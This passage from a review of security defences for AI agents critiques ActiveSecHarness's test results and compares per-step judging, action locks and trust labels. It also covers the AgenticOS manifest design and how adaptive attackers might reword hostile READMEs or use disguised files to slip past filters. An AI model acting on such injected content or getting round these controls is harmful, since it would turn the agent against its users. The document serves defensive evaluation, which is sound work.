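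For the "out of sample" run, the researchers removed shortcuts that depended on the fixtures' own tags, and the rules then missed eight attacks. Three would have done nothing when run, but the other five exposed real gaps, such as programs disguised as other kinds of file. The researchers added five rules for those gaps and reached 100% on the same fixtures, which is little evidence of how the rules would perform on new attacks. The 93.9% doesn't measure performance on attacks that an outsider would invent either, because the researchers had used one catalogue of attack types to design both the rules and the fixtures.

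A second test used 12 attacks and 12 harmless jobs, each with five steps.

| Method | Attacks stopped | Harmless jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each step alone | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Lock most actions after any outside or sensitive text | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| ActiveSecHarness with two-part labels | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The simple lock shows why the labels need more than one level of trust. Most programming jobs begin with an outside bug report, and the lock stopped them as soon as the agent tried to edit code. ActiveSecHarness let them continue because the researchers had included a summary or another step that changed the label at the right moment. A live agent would have to reach those steps itself.

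The comparison with judging each step alone is less fair than it looks, because two of the four attacks that method missed used a hostile archive and a disguised program, which ActiveSecHarness could catch by inspecting the files. Only the other two clearly required a memory of earlier steps. The test also included only 12 attacks, so the paper's confidence interval for ActiveSecHarness extends down to a success rate of 74%.

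*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving this kind of control into the operating system. Before an agent starts, a manifest declares the files, network domains and tools its task requires. The system then builds an interface that contains only those operations, so an agent with no declared network access has no function for opening a connection. The design relies on a trusted party to get the manifest right, which is difficult when the agent is a coding agent whose needs become clear only as it works.

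### Attackers who can adapt

All these trials used attacks fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adjust after each failure, as those studied by Nasr and colleagues did. Adjusting would help more against some defences than others. Rewording a README may get it past an injection filter or a judging model, but it doesn't change where a file path leads or which server a connection reaches. An attacker facing fixed rules has to find an action that the rules overlook, while one facing AIRGuard could look for actions that seem low-risk. Even with these fixed attacks, AIRGuard's failure to recognise the danger accounted for 11 of the 17 attacks that succeeded with the two GPT models on AgentTrap.

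Developers who test their own defence may also leave out of the test whatever they overlooked in the design. AgentTrap shares several authors with AIRGuard, although DTAP-150 comes from another group. Zhu and colleagues wrote 21 of their 23 tasks but were testing other people's products, so they had less reason to favour a good result. The same team wrote both the rules and the attacks for ActiveSecHarness, and the rules still had five gaps. An outsider who had read the rules would probably find more.
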